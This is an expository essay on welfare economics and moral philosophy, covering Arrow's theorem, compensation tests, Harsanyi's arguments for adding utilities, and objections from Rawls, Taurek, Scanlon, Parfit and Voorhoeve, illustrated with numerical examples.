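Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, shows that rankings omit how strongly people prefer one option to another. Four kindergarten children prefer an option that would give them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000, while a fifth will die unless she gets the other option. Someone who knew only their rankings might reasonably side with the majority. Rankings also omit people's levels of well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares taking money from Peter to give to Paul when Peter is rich and Paul is poor with the same transfer when Peter is poor and Paul is rich. Paul favours the transfer and Peter opposes it in both cases,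 so someone who knows only their rankings can't tell the cases apart.

Arrow's conditions also require some consistency in how a method treats different sets of preferences. Bergson and Samuelson wanted to rank outcomes given the preferences people have, and saw no need for that ranking to be consistent with the one they would give if people's tastes changed. Samuelson could therefore accept the theorem and still deny that it applied to their function.

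### Why cardinal utility is not enough

Rankings omit how strongly people feel, but measuring this isn't enough on its own to avoid Arrow's result. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that the result still holds with cardinal utilities if we can't compare them between people. That includes von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which seem well suited to measuring strength of feeling and which Harsanyi used in his argument for the sum.

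The reason is the independence condition, which lets us use only the utilities of A and B when we rank A against B. For Ada, these are 10 and 4. By choosing a new zero and unit for her scale, we can turn them into any other two numbers with the larger one first, such as 1 and 0, so we can learn from them only that she prefers A to B. The gap in utility between A and B is also one and a half times the gap between B and C, but that comparison involves C, so we can't use it and are left with only people's rankings.

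If units are comparable, the statement that Ada gains twice what Ben loses stays true under every permitted rescaling, so a rule can use it. The sum then meets all of Arrow's conditions. Ranking options by their totals can't produce a cycle, the totals for two options don't depend on a third, and nobody is a dictator because large enough gains to others can outweigh anyone's loss. Suppose Ada gets 9 from X, 1 from Y and 0 from Z, while Ben and Cora each get 3 from their first choice, 2 from their second and 0 from their third. With the same rankings that produced a cycle under majority rule, the totals are 11 for X, 4 for Y and 5 for Z, so the sum ranks X first, Z second and Y third.

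Being able to compare people's utility levels would also be enough, because maximin meets Arrow's conditions too. So would a common zero line, because the head-count rule then meets them. In List's classification, some rule meets the conditions exactly when at least one of the three kinds of comparison is meaningful.

If we can compare both levels and units of utility, we have to choose between rules. The economists Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers proved in 1978 that a few further conditions leave only leximin and the sum, though they don't settle how the sum handles ties. The rule must ignore people's names and anyone who is indifferent between all the options, respect a stronger form of the Pareto principle, and not always let the best-off person have their way. For Ada and Ben, choosing between leximin and the sum means choosing between B and A.

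### Giving up independence

We can also escape Arrow's result by dropping independence while still using only rankings. The Borda count, for example, gives each option points for its place in each person's ranking. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three voters rank four candidates, and candidate B beats candidate A by 11 points to 10. If one voter who already prefers A moves B from second place to last, B drops to 9 and A wins, although no voter has changed their mind about which of the two is better.

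Pearce thinks a rational observer should violate independence. If someone ranks several options between A and B, that is a hint that the gap in utility between them is large, and an observer with no other information should use it. Sen had already pointed out that many options can fit into a small gap, and that a large gap can be empty because nobody proposed anything in between. So the hint is useful but can mislead, and people who know that the options between A and B are being counted can exploit this by lying about their rankings.

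Another approach compares what people have instead of their utilities. If Ada and Ben each have a basket of food, and both would rather have Ada's, we have a reason to move food from her to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Arrow's condition excludes this information, because it involves a third situation in which Ada and Ben swap baskets. If we use it, we can construct consistent rankings from preferences alone. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) concludes that the old claim that social choice requires comparisons between people is false on a narrow reading but defensible on a broad one. This approach fits that conclusion, since it still compares people, though not their utilities. But if Ben is in constant pain and his basket is identical to Ada's, neither has any reason to want to swap, so the approach doesn't take his pain into account.

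### Could the winners compensate the losers?

Kaldor hoped that his compensation test would let economists judge policies without any of these comparisons. The example under discussion was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which made bread cheaper and landlords poorer. The encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* recounts Roy Harrod's argument that the gains exceeded the landlords' losses only if we treat the people affected as equal in some sense, which Lionel Robbins thought economists were not entitled to do. Kaldor replied that we need only ask whether the winners could more than compensate the landlords, and he treated whether anyone should actually pay as a separate question.

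This test can contradict itself by counting both a change and its reversal as improvements. Suppose Ada has two loaves of bread and Ben has one cheese, and a change would leave her with one loaf and him with two cheeses. Both would rather have a loaf and a cheese than two of either. After the change, Ben could give Ada a cheese, which would make her better off than before and him no worse off, so the change counts as an improvement. If the change is then reversed, Ada could give Ben a loaf, which would make him better off than he was with two cheeses and leave her with one loaf, as she had before the reversal, so the reversal also counts as an improvement.

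John Hicks proposed asking instead whether the losers could pay the winners to give up the change, and Tibor Scitovsky proposed requiring a change to pass both tests. Passing both prevents this contradiction, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the combined test can still rank several options inconsistently.

A more basic objection is that the test treats a pound as worth the same to everyone. Suppose Ada, a millionaire, would pay £5,000 to have a flight path moved from her house to Ben's. Ben earns £15,000 a year and would need £3,000 to compensate for the noise. The move passes Kaldor's test because Ada would pay more than Ben needs. If she actually pays him £4,000, both are better off and the Pareto principle already favours the deal. If she pays nothing, he loses sleep and she gains something that may matter very little to her. Comparing £5,000 with £3,000 then supports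 the move only if a pound does as much good for Ada as for Ben, which is a unit comparison of their utilities.

Rich people can usually offer more for whatever they want, so a government that kept using the test would tend to move the flight paths over people like Ben. A defender can reply that projects should be judged by the money they create, while taxes and benefits take care of fairness, and that most people will gain from some projects and lose from others. That would be a good reply if governments did make up the losses, or if the gains were spread evenly.

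Many cost-benefit analysts still add up what people would pay, but others give more weight to a poor person's pound. If a pound matters twice as much to Ben as to Ada, his £3,000 loss counts as £6,000 against her gain of £5,000, and the flight path stays where it is. Choosing that weight means deciding how much Ben's losses matter compared with Ada's gains, which is the judgement Kaldor hoped to avoid.

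## Harsanyi's arguments for adding utilities

If we can compare Ben's gains with Ada's, we can add them up, but we still need a reason to. Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham never argued for adding utilities rather than, say, giving extra weight to the worse off. Harsanyi tried to supply that argument in papers of 1953 and 1955 by deriving addition from the way rational people choose between gambles.

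### The aggregation theorem

The 1955 argument has three premises:

- Each person's ranking of prospects meets the four conditions of expected utility theory, so it yields a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale.
- The moral ranking of prospects meets the same four conditions.
- The ex ante Pareto principle holds.

Harsanyi defended the second premise by saying that people deciding what is good for society should be at least as rational as they are about their own affairs. The third leaves no room for a good of the state or of culture over and above the good of individuals. If all three are true, the moral ranking orders prospects by a weighted sum,

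W = a₁U₁ + … + aₙUₙ,

where every weight a is positive and every U is a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Harsanyi took these utilities to represent preferences. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk follow the philosopher John Broome and take them to represent how good prospects are for each person. The proof is the same either way.

### A proof with fruit

Suppose Ada and Ben both like bananas most and coconuts least, so a banana has utility 1 and a coconut has utility 0 for each of them. An apple has utility 0.6 for Ada, and a strawberry has utility 0.5 for Ben. We want to know how good it would be to give Ada an apple and Ben a strawberry.

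The moral ranking needs its own scale. We can score a banana for each of them at 1 and a coconut for each at 0. Let *x* be the score of the apple and the strawberry. This means giving them those fruits is as good as a gamble that gives both of them bananas with probability *x* and both of them coconuts otherwise.

Now compare two ways of using a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared toss | Ada gets an apple, Ben a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
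| Split toss | Ada gets an apple, Ben a coconut | Ada gets a coconut, Ben a strawberry |

In both tosses, Ada has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Ben has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Since the two tosses are equally good for Ada and equally good for Ben, the ex ante Pareto principle implies that the tosses are equally good overall.

The shared toss scores half of *x*, because two coconuts score 0. To score the split toss, let *w* be the score of giving Ada a banana and Ben a coconut. Ada values an apple as much as a 60 per cent chance of a banana, with a coconut otherwise, and Ben gets a coconut in any case. So giving Ada an apple and Ben a coconut is as good as a 60 per cent chance of *w* and a 40 per cent chance of 0, which makes its score 0.6*w*. If *v* is the score of giving Ben a banana and Ada a coconut, the same reasoning gives Ben's strawberry and Ada's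 coconut a score of 0.5*v*. The split toss therefore scores half of 0.6*w* + 0.5*v*. Since the tosses are equally good,

x = 0.6w + 0.5v.

The same steps work for any other fruit. For two bananas they give *w* + *v*, and we set the value of two bananas at 1, so the weights sum to 1.

The adding of utilities follows from how the premises treat gambles, although no premise mentions it. The score of a gamble is the average of the scores of its outcomes, and the Pareto principle lets us replace an outcome in which both people gain with a coin toss in which only one of them does.

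The proof assumes that any fruit for Ada can be paired with any fruit for Ben, an assumption Harsanyi didn't state until 1992. Other proofs don't need this assumption, but without it the weights may not be unique. If Ada and Ben had identical preferences about everything on offer, for example, any two positive weights would produce the same ranking. In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato sets out how much of the Pareto principle each version needs. If we require only that society be indifferent whenever everyone is, some weights can be negative, so that a person's gain counts against an outcome. The full principle makes all the weights positive.

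### The open weights

Suppose the alternative is to give Ben a banana and Ada a coconut, which scores *v*.

| Ada's weight (w) | Ben's weight (v) | Apple for Ada, strawberry for Ben | Coconut for Ada, banana for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.8 |

Equal weights favour the apple and the strawberry, and the unequal weights favour Ben's banana. Both sets of weights satisfy all three premises.

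In the original example, Harsanyi's premises require us to add a positive multiple of Ben's utility to Ada's, but any of options A, B and C can still rank first, depending on which multiple we choose.

We can always remove the weights from the formula by building them into the units of each person's scale. Harsanyi later proposed choosing units that make the weights equal, but Mongin and Pivato object in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that none of his premises justifies that choice. They prefer his 1955 view that different moral judges might weight people differently.

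One way to fix the weights is to add a premise about impartiality. Suppose we can tell when Ada and Ben are equally well off, and that it makes no moral difference which of them is at a high level and which at a low one. Then

U_Ada(high) + U_Ben(low) = U_Ada(low) + U_Ben(high),

and rearranging gives

U_Ada(high) − U_Ada(low) = U_Ben(high) − U_Ben(low).

Moving either person from the low level to the high one now counts equally. But this argument requires comparing levels between people, which we can't do from their separate preferences alone. Karni and Weymark (2024) use a different impartiality condition, which applies when two people have opposed preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. They derive a sum in which each person's utility runs from 0 to 1.

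Harsanyi thought that people who satisfy his premises act as if they compared utilities, whatever they believe about such comparisons, much as a rational gambler acts as if she assigned probabilities. That is correct, but an official satisfies the premises equally well by giving Ben a weight of 0.8 or 0.5.

### Choosing without knowing who one is

Harsanyi's 1953 argument uses the thought experiment behind his preference for mean utility, in which someone chooses between societies knowing they have an equal chance of being anyone in the one they choose. The equal chance is meant to keep self-interest out of the choice. In his essay in Sen and Williams's collection, Harsanyi says that a man who prefers capitalism because it has made him a millionaire is expressing a personal preference, not a moral judgement.

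In the fruit example, an impartial observer imagines having an even chance of being Ada with an apple or Ben with a strawberry, and of having that person's tastes. Harsanyi assumes that the observer obeys expected utility theory and would rank prospects exactly as Ada does if certain of being Ada. The observer also has to place Ada's life and Ben's life on one scale, which requires what philosophers call extended preferences.

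Suppose one observer assigns a utility of 0.1 to being Ada with a coconut and 0.9 to being Ada with a banana. Ada's apple is 60 per cent of the way up this range, at 0.58. If the observer assigns 0.3 to being Ben with a coconut and 0.7 to being Ben with a banana, Ben's strawberry is halfway up his range, at 0.5. Giving Ada the apple and Ben the strawberry then yields an average utility of 0.54, compared with only 0.4 for giving Ada the coconut and Ben the banana. Another observer might swap the two ranges, so that Ada's runs from 0.3 to 0.7 and Ben's from 0.1 to 0.9. The averages are then 0.52 and 0.6, so by this observer's figures Ben should get the banana.

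Both observers give themselves an equal chance of being either person, but they disagree because each gives more weight to the person whose life they think has the wider range. Harsanyi expected well-informed observers to agree about the ranges. He relied on a "similarity postulate", the assumption that people react to things in much the same way once we allow for differences in taste and background.

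The equal chances also need a defence. In *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, Mongin (2001) distinguishes two steps in Harsanyi's argument, the first from impartiality to ignorance and the second from ignorance to equal probabilities. The second step relies on the principle that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we know nothing that favours one of them. Many people reject that principle, and if observers may use their own probabilities instead, they will weight people differently. We could insist on equal chances because everyone matters equally. That is a reasonable moral premise, but it assumes the equal treatment that Harsanyi hoped to derive from the observer's ignorance.

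It is also hard to decide what the observer shouldn't know. The economist William Vickrey, who published a similar idea in 1945, hid only the observer's future income. Mongin objects that people who judge every life by their own tastes aren't impartial enough. Harsanyi's observer must set those tastes aside too, but then it is unclear whose judgement we are using.

John Rawls used a similar device in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) but reached a different conclusion. His parties choose principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their place in society. They don't use probabilities, and they follow the maximin rule, which makes the worst position as good as possible. Rawls measured positions by goods such as income and liberty, but if we treat Ada's and Ben's original utilities as comparable and apply both rules to them, Harsanyi's observer chooses A, which has the highest average,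 while maximin selects B.

Harsanyi called maximin "a highly irrational decision rule". If Ada's utility in A were a million instead of 10, maximin would still select B. Rawls thought that adding utilities ignores the separateness of persons. He also held that maximin suits this particular choice because the parties have no basis for probabilities and could otherwise end up with a life they couldn't accept. These are good reasons for caution, but they don't require a rule as cautious as maximin. Mongin and Pivato describe intermediate rules, including one that averages the lowest utility and the sum.

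### Diamond's objection

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the moral ranking shouldn't obey expected utility theory, because it matters whether people get a fair chance. Suppose Ada and Ben have equal weights, and one of them will get a banana and the other a coconut. We could give the banana to Ada or toss a coin for it. Both prospects score 0.5, so Harsanyi has to call them equally good. Diamond thinks the coin toss is better because it gives Ben a chance.

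This conflicts with the condition that mixing the same prospect into both sides of a choice doesn't change which side is better. Giving Ada the banana is as good as giving it to Ben. If we mix a 50 per cent chance that Ada gets the banana anyway into both options, the first still gives it to Ada for certain, and the second becomes the coin toss. So the condition requires the coin toss to be exactly as good as giving the banana to Ada.

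Harsanyi replied that Ada and Ben have already taken part in the "great lottery of life", in which each had an equal chance of being the other. This does little for Ben, who can point out that he is being denied a real coin toss.

A better reply is that losing a fair toss and being passed over are different outcomes for Ben. If we describe them separately, the coin toss can be better without breaking any condition of expected utility theory. But if anyone could use this reply whenever the theory gives an unwelcome answer, the theory would rule nothing out. The reply is safest when the person passed over has a real complaint, as Ben plausibly does here. If we accept it, the utilities we add have to include how people were treated as well as which fruit they got.

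### Agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs

The fruit proof assumes that everyone agrees that the coin is fair. If Ben thought it favoured heads, the two tosses would no longer be equally good for him. He would prefer the shared toss, in which heads gives him the strawberry.

People often disagree about probabilities, and they can then agree on a plan for incompatible reasons, which Mongin calls spurious unanimity. Suppose Ada thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a river will flood, and Ben thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it won't. If they bet on it, the winner gains 10 units of utility and the loser loses 12. Each expects to gain 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2, so by the ex ante Pareto principle they should bet. But their total utility will fall by 2 whether or not the river floods.

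The conflict is general. Mongin proved in 1995 that if two people have different tastes and assign different probabilities to events, but agree about at least one pair of prospects, no moral ranking can satisfy all of Harsanyi's premises.

Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler respond by applying the Pareto principle only where people agree about the relevant probabilities. This excludes the flood bet, and the social utility of outcomes is still a weighted sum of individual utilities. Mongin and Pivato show that the restricted principle can also endorse a bad bet. Suppose a letter is in the left, middle or right drawer, with probabilities of 49, 2 and 49 per cent. Ada learns that it isn't on the right, and Ben learns that it isn't on the left. Each is now about 96 per cent sure that it isn't in the middle, so both favour a bet that pays if it isn't, and the restricted principle endorses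 that bet. But anyone who knows what both of them have learned can tell that the letter is in the middle and the bet will lose.

This objection weakens Harsanyi's argument less than Diamond's objection does. Harsanyi wanted to count informed preferences, and Ada and Ben would drop the bet on the drawers as soon as they talked to each other. His argument is weaker for questions such as the long-run effects of a new technology, where people may still disagree after sharing everything they know.

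### Rejecting the Pareto principle for prospects

Some critics reject the ex ante Pareto principle even when everyone agrees about the probabilities. Mongin and Pivato give an example in which a fair coin decides who does well.

| | Ada, heads | Ben, heads | Ada, tails | Ben, tails | Expected utility for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gap | 9 | 81 | 81 | 9 | 45 |
| Narrow gap | 25 | 64 | 64 | 25 | 44.5 |

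Ada and Ben both prefer the wide gap, because its expected utility is slightly higher. But suppose a planner uses the square-root rule to give priority to the worse off. However the coin lands, the wide gap scores 3 + 9 = 12 and the narrow gap scores 5 + 8 = 13. Since the planner will prefer the narrow gap after either result, there seems to be no reason to wait for the coin before choosing it.

Adler, for example, applies the principle to outcomes but not to prospects. This difference affects policy, because people who judge by final outcomes will usually spend more on preventing pandemics and terrorist attacks, which put everyone at slight risk and then severely harm a few.

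Rejecting the principle also has a drawback, because the planner must then forbid a gamble that Ada and Ben both want and understand and that affects nobody else. Forbidding it would be easier to justify if the worst result were terrible, but here the person who loses the toss ends up with 9 instead of 25.

### Adding without gambles

Harsanyi also endorsed an argument by the economist Marcus Fleming that doesn't involve risk, so neither Diamond's coin nor the flood bet affects it. Its main premise is that if two outcomes differ only in how they affect two people, everyone else's situation doesn't affect which is better. We can use a small gain for Ada as a unit. We then find a gain for Ben that is exactly as good, then a further gain for him that is again as good, and so on, and do the same for Cora. By the premise, gains matched between Ada and Ben stay matched whatever Cora has. We can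 then rank outcomes by adding up the number of units each person has. The argument requires at least three people, and it assumes that sufficiently small changes never cause a sudden jump in the ranking.

Egalitarians can reject the main premise, because they may think that how much it matters to help Ada depends on whether she is already better off than Cora. Prioritarians can accept it, because the steps measure how much a gain matters morally. If gains to badly off people matter more, each step lower down will contain less well-being. So Fleming's argument supports adding up some quantity, but leaves open whether that quantity is well-being.

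### Sen and Weymark's objection

Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark think the aggregation theorem has the same gap. Even if Harsanyi's premises are true, he has shown only that the moral ranking is based on the sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, while utilitarians want to add well-being. Weymark's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991) made the objection widely known.

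Suppose that well-being has its own scale and that each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the square root of their well-being. Each person is then cautious about risking their well-being. They are indifferent between a well-being of 25 for certain and an even chance of 100 or 0, because the certain option has a utility of 5 and the gamble's two outcomes have utilities of 10 and 0, which average 5.

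| | Ada's well-being | Ben's well-being | Sum of well-being | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal lives | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| Equal lives | 36 | 36 | 72 | 6 + 6 = 12 |

A utilitarian who adds well-being ranks the unequal lives above the equal ones. Harsanyi's theorem with equal weights gives the opposite ranking, so in this case it supports prioritarianism.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept this point but think the theorem still matters, because it links attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality. If it is right for one person to be cautious with her own well-being, the moral ranking should give priority to the worse off, and to the same degree. If people should maximise their expected well-being, the moral ranking should be based on the sum of everyone's well-being. The earlier prioritarian planner broke this link by taking square roots of utilities that already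 reflected Ada's and Ben's caution, and so went against what they both wanted.

### Replies to the objection

Harsanyi answered that people's choices under risk reveal how much things matter to them. Someone who pays $5 for one chance in a thousand of winning $1,000 must care at least a thousand times as much about winning $1,000 as about losing $5, perhaps because he badly needs a car. Someone who risks her life escaping a despotic government to go to university must value education very highly. These examples show that taking risks can be evidence of strong desire, but they don't establish that utility is proportional to well-being, since a more cautious student might have as much to gain from a degree and still stay at home.

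Harsanyi could close the gap by assuming that a prospect is better for someone exactly when it has more expected well-being. Broome calls this Bernoulli's hypothesis, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. He admits that it looks implausible at first, because it makes a coin toss between doubling your well-being and losing all of it as good as keeping what you have. But he doubts that we have any clear idea of amounts of well-being before we think about risk. We know that one life is better than another, but perhaps not how much better. If so, we can use the hypothesis to define those amounts.

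Greaves develops a similar reply. A box that is "twice as big" needs a door twice as wide if "big" refers to width, but not if it refers to volume, and ordinary talk about size doesn't settle which is meant. Greaves argues that "well-being" was similarly indefinite before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to make it precise by tying it to von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. On this view, we can't suppose, as in the table, that Ada's well-being is 100 and her utility 10 without first saying how we measured the 100.

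A hedonist could instead measure well-being by counting the smallest noticeable steps in pleasure, or by the firing rate of some type of neuron. Greaves concedes that Sen and Weymark would be right if "well-being" already referred to such a measure, but thinks these measures may not track how much a change matters to the person. Her reply works well against critics who can't say what they mean by an amount of well-being, but less well against a hedonist who can. She also accepts that it doesn't determine the weights.

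In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) instead grant that amounts of well-being exist independently of gambles. They imagine a utilitarian who, like Bentham, ranks outcomes by adding these amounts, and suppose that this ranking can be extended to gambles while satisfying Harsanyi's premises. The same ranking then comes both from adding well-being and from adding weighted utilities. Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that, when the possible outcomes are varied enough, this can happen only if each person's utility is their well-being measured with a different zero and unit. Anyone else who accepts Harsanyi's premises must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of well-being.

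Greaves objects that the proof assumes people have definite amounts of well-being, which she thinks they don't. But the proof is useful to people who believe in such amounts, because it identifies what they have to give up. In the table, adding well-being and adding utilities lead to opposite rankings, so a Benthamite utilitarian can't accept all of Harsanyi's premises and also think that Ada and Ben are right to be that cautious. Such a utilitarian must either call their caution a mistake about their own good or sometimes choose for them a gamble that is worse for both.

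## Moral objections to adding one person's good to another's

Many philosophers object to adding utilities because a person who loses gets nothing from somebody else's gain. This objection has nothing to do with Harsanyi's gambles, and it applies even if we can compare people's gains and losses exactly. If we know that Ada would gain 6 and Ben would lose 3, we still have to ask whether her gain can justify his loss.

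### The separateness of persons

Rawls made the best-known version of the objection in *A Theory of Justice*. In a passage that *The Separateness of Persons Objection* quotes, he wrote that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". We can set out the charge in five steps:

1. It is rational for a person to accept a loss for the sake of a larger gain to herself, as when she goes to the dentist.
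2. What justifies the loss is that the person who bears it also gets the gain.
3. Utilitarians apply the same rule to a whole society, and accept a loss to one person for the sake of a larger gain to another.
4. When the loss and the gain fall to different people, the gain does not make up for the loss to the person who bears it.
5. So utilitarians treat a society as if it were one person, and have no justification for the losses they impose.

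Sen and Williams compare the people in a utilitarian sum to petrol tanks in a study of national fuel consumption, where only the total matters. Liberty Fund's *A Critique of Preferentism* similarly objects that adding preferences involves detaching them from the people who hold them.

A utilitarian can accept the first four steps and reject the fifth. Ben's loss is real, nobody has compensated him for it, and we should regret it. But Ada had more to gain than he had to lose, and if they matter equally, that is a reason to help her. This reasoning doesn't treat them as one person, and it doesn't depend on the dentist analogy. *Separate people have independent value* goes further and argues that only views that add people's good together fully respect the separateness of persons. If torturing five people to death is no worse than torturing one, the suffering of the other four makes no difference.

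The reply answers the charge that utilitarians confuse a society with a person. The fourth step also counts against many views besides utilitarianism. Maximin would often take from Ada to help Ben, and his gain doesn't compensate her either. Only a rule that never imposed a loss on anyone would avoid the problem, and such a rule would almost never recommend a change in policy.

In *Two Dogmas of Deontology* (2008), Alastair Norcross distinguishes two objections to adding up harms across people. A critic might deny that harms to different people add up to a worse outcome, or accept that they do but deny that the total determines what we ought to do.

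### Taurek's coin toss

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denies that the deaths of five people are a worse outcome than the death of one. He imagines that he has a drug that six people need to survive. David needs all of it, and the other five need a fifth each. Most people would save the five. Taurek would toss a coin, which gives each person an even chance, and he would still toss it if there were fifty people on the other side. (Lang and Lawlor (2016), in *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism*, point out that he argues for something weaker than a duty to give everyone equal chances.)

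Suppose David owns a drug that could save either him or five other people. Taurek thinks David would do nothing wrong by taking it himself, and that if David may put his own life first, anyone else who owned the drug could give it to him. Taurek concludes that nobody has a duty to save the five. If someone told David that five deaths would be worse than one, he could ask "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose a life, but none of them would lose more because four others were dying too, just as many people's headaches don't add up to a migraine for any of them.

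Taurek would save five objects from a fire rather than one, if all six were equally valuable, because the five are worth more to him. But he cares about people because of what each of them stands to lose. Sanders (1988), in *Why the numbers should sometimes count*, describes this as a contrast between losses *to* people and losses *of* people, but argues that the numbers are always relevant.

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, answers that David's permission to put his own life first doesn't extend to other people choosing whom to save. Even if a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, it doesn't follow that a bystander who would lose nothing either way may save the man's arm and let the stranger die. Taurek accepts that the bystander may do this, but few others would.

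Parfit also defends the idea of a total amount of suffering. Someone who has fifty headaches over a year suffers more than someone who has one, although he never feels fifty headaches at once. If a total can cover pains at different times, it is hard to see why it can't cover pains in different people. Taurek doesn't object to comparing one person's pain with another's, so he can't object that the figures are meaningless. He could still say that the total doesn't matter morally, but then he would have to hold that it is no worse for a million people to be in pain than for one person to be.

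Parfit agrees that there is some value in giving David a chance with a coin toss, but he thinks the five lives count for more. He believes that saving the larger group expresses equal concern for everyone, because "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

### The transmitter room

T. M. Scanlon's objection concerns what we owe to people rather than how good outcomes are. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argued that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. People may object to a principle only because of how it would affect them individually, and they can't combine their objections. Philosophers call this view contractualism.

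Scanlon imagines that Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. We can free him only by switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, during a World Cup match that has another hour to run. His injury won't get worse if he waits, but the shocks will continue. If Jones would lose 10,000 points of utility by waiting and each viewer would lose one point from the interruption, total utility is higher if we leave him there once more than 10,000 people are watching. Scanlon says we should free him at once, however many viewers there are, because no viewer has a complaint anywhere near as serious as his.

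Contractualists can still object to some very small harms. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, discusses acts of pollution that each cost any one person less than ten cents. If thousands of people pollute, the total cost to each victim may be large, and each victim then has a strong objection to a principle that allows such pollution. This reasoning adds up burdens within one life, so it doesn't raise Rawls's problem with adding one person's good to another's.

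Contractualists have a harder time explaining why we should save the five rather than David, since each of the six has the same complaint about being left to die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one answer. With one person on each side, the two claims balance and we should toss a coin. If we still toss a coin after four more people join one side, we act as if they weren't there. Each of them can object to that, so the extra claims should break the tie.

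Breaking ties doesn't help when the harms are unequal. In one of Parfit's later examples, we can help a woman called Blue a great deal or help everyone a little.

| | Blue lives to | Each of a million others lives to |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 30 | 30 |
| Treat Blue | 70 | 30 |
| Treat everyone | 35 | 35 |

The treatment meant for Blue alone would give her 40 more years of life, while the other would give nobody more than 5. If we compare people only one at a time, we have to treat Blue. Parfit thinks this is clearly wrong, because everyone would otherwise die equally young and treating everyone would add about five million years of life in total. He seems right, and the case is a serious problem for any view that never lets people combine their claims.

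In 2002, Scanlon called his treatment of aggregation the "least satisfactory" part of his book (quoted in Zhang 2024, *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*).

### A life against many headaches

Norcross accepts the conclusion that Scanlon's example is meant to discredit. In *Comparing Harms* (1997), he argues that preventing enough headaches could justify letting someone die. He thinks we already accept similar trades. A lower speed limit would save lives every year, but we keep the current one because people want shorter journeys, and few of us regard this as a grave wrong.

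A second argument proceeds by small steps. One death seems better than a large number of people becoming paralysed. Those cases of paralysis seem better than a much larger number of people each losing a leg, and so on, through slightly smaller harms, down to a vast number of headaches. If each outcome is better than the next, and "better than" is transitive, one death is better than the headaches. Anyone who disagrees has to either give up transitivity or identify a step at which no number of slightly smaller harms is as bad as the larger one.

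The speed limit is less damaging to Scanlon's view than it looks. Each driver accepts a small risk in return for many shorter journeys, so we can justify the limit to her without adding her gains to anyone else's. The same reasoning justifies a headache remedy that kills one person in a billion. But suppose an official plans to add this remedy to the water supply for a billion people, and a test then shows that Cora is the one who will die. She would now have a decisive complaint, although the expected number of deaths hasn't changed. Opponents of adding one person's gains to another's have to explain why learning who will die should matter so much.

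### Counting only claims of similar strength

Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, defends a position between Norcross's view and Scanlon's strictest one. He imagines a health manager who must choose between saving one young adult's life and preventing some number of lesser harms. He thinks the manager should prevent paraplegia if there are enough cases, but should save the life rather than prevent any number of mild headaches.

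On Voorhoeve's view, a person's claim is stronger the more she stands to gain and the worse off she would otherwise be. The decision-maker finds the strongest claim, discards any competing claim that is too weak by comparison, and adds up the rest. A claim is too weak if morality would not allow its holder to put it ahead of the strongest claim. A man who is about to become paraplegic may use his own medicine on himself instead of giving it to a dying stranger, so his claim counts against a death. He may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache, so a claim to headache relief is discarded. Like Taurek, Voorhoeve starts from what people may do for themselves, but he uses it to decide which claims to add.

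In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and philosophers, about 64 per cent gave Voorhoeve's answers to both questions. Another 31 per cent would put the single life ahead of any number of either harm, and only about 5 per cent thought that enough headaches could outweigh it. As he says, the sample isn't representative. He also cites Oregon's 1990 attempt to set priorities for Medicaid, the public health programme for poor people. Officials ranked capping teeth above treating appendicitis, and the public was outraged.

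One problem with the view is that an option the manager won't choose can change her decision. Suppose that losing a finger is serious enough to count against paraplegia but not against death, and that she can prevent either a thousand cases of paraplegia or a billion lost fingers. On this view, she should save the fingers. But if she had a third option, saving one person from dying, the fingers would no longer count, and she should prevent the paraplegia.

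Voorhoeve compares this to a promise. You may keep your spare room empty rather than take in an asylum seeker. If a friend you once promised a stay asks for the room, you can't refuse him just to keep it empty, but you may give it to the asylum seeker instead. The friend's request changes what you may do even though he doesn't get the room. This is a good answer if we want to know how to act, but a social welfare function has to rank the paraplegia against the fingers the same way whether or not anyone is dying. Voorhoeve's view is a rule for choosing among the available options and can't supply a single ranking of outcomes.

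### Maximin and priority to the worse off

The objections so far mostly involve large groups, but adding can seem wrong even with two people.

| | Ada | Ben | Sum | Lowest | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal outcome | 9 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| More equal outcome | 4 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 2 + 2.24 = 4.24 |

The sum favours the unequal outcome. Maximin favours the more equal one:

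W = min(U₁, …, Uₙ)

A prioritarian rule favours it too, if we use square roots. Its general form is

W = g(U₁) + … + g(Uₙ),

where g is the function that flattens out as utility rises.

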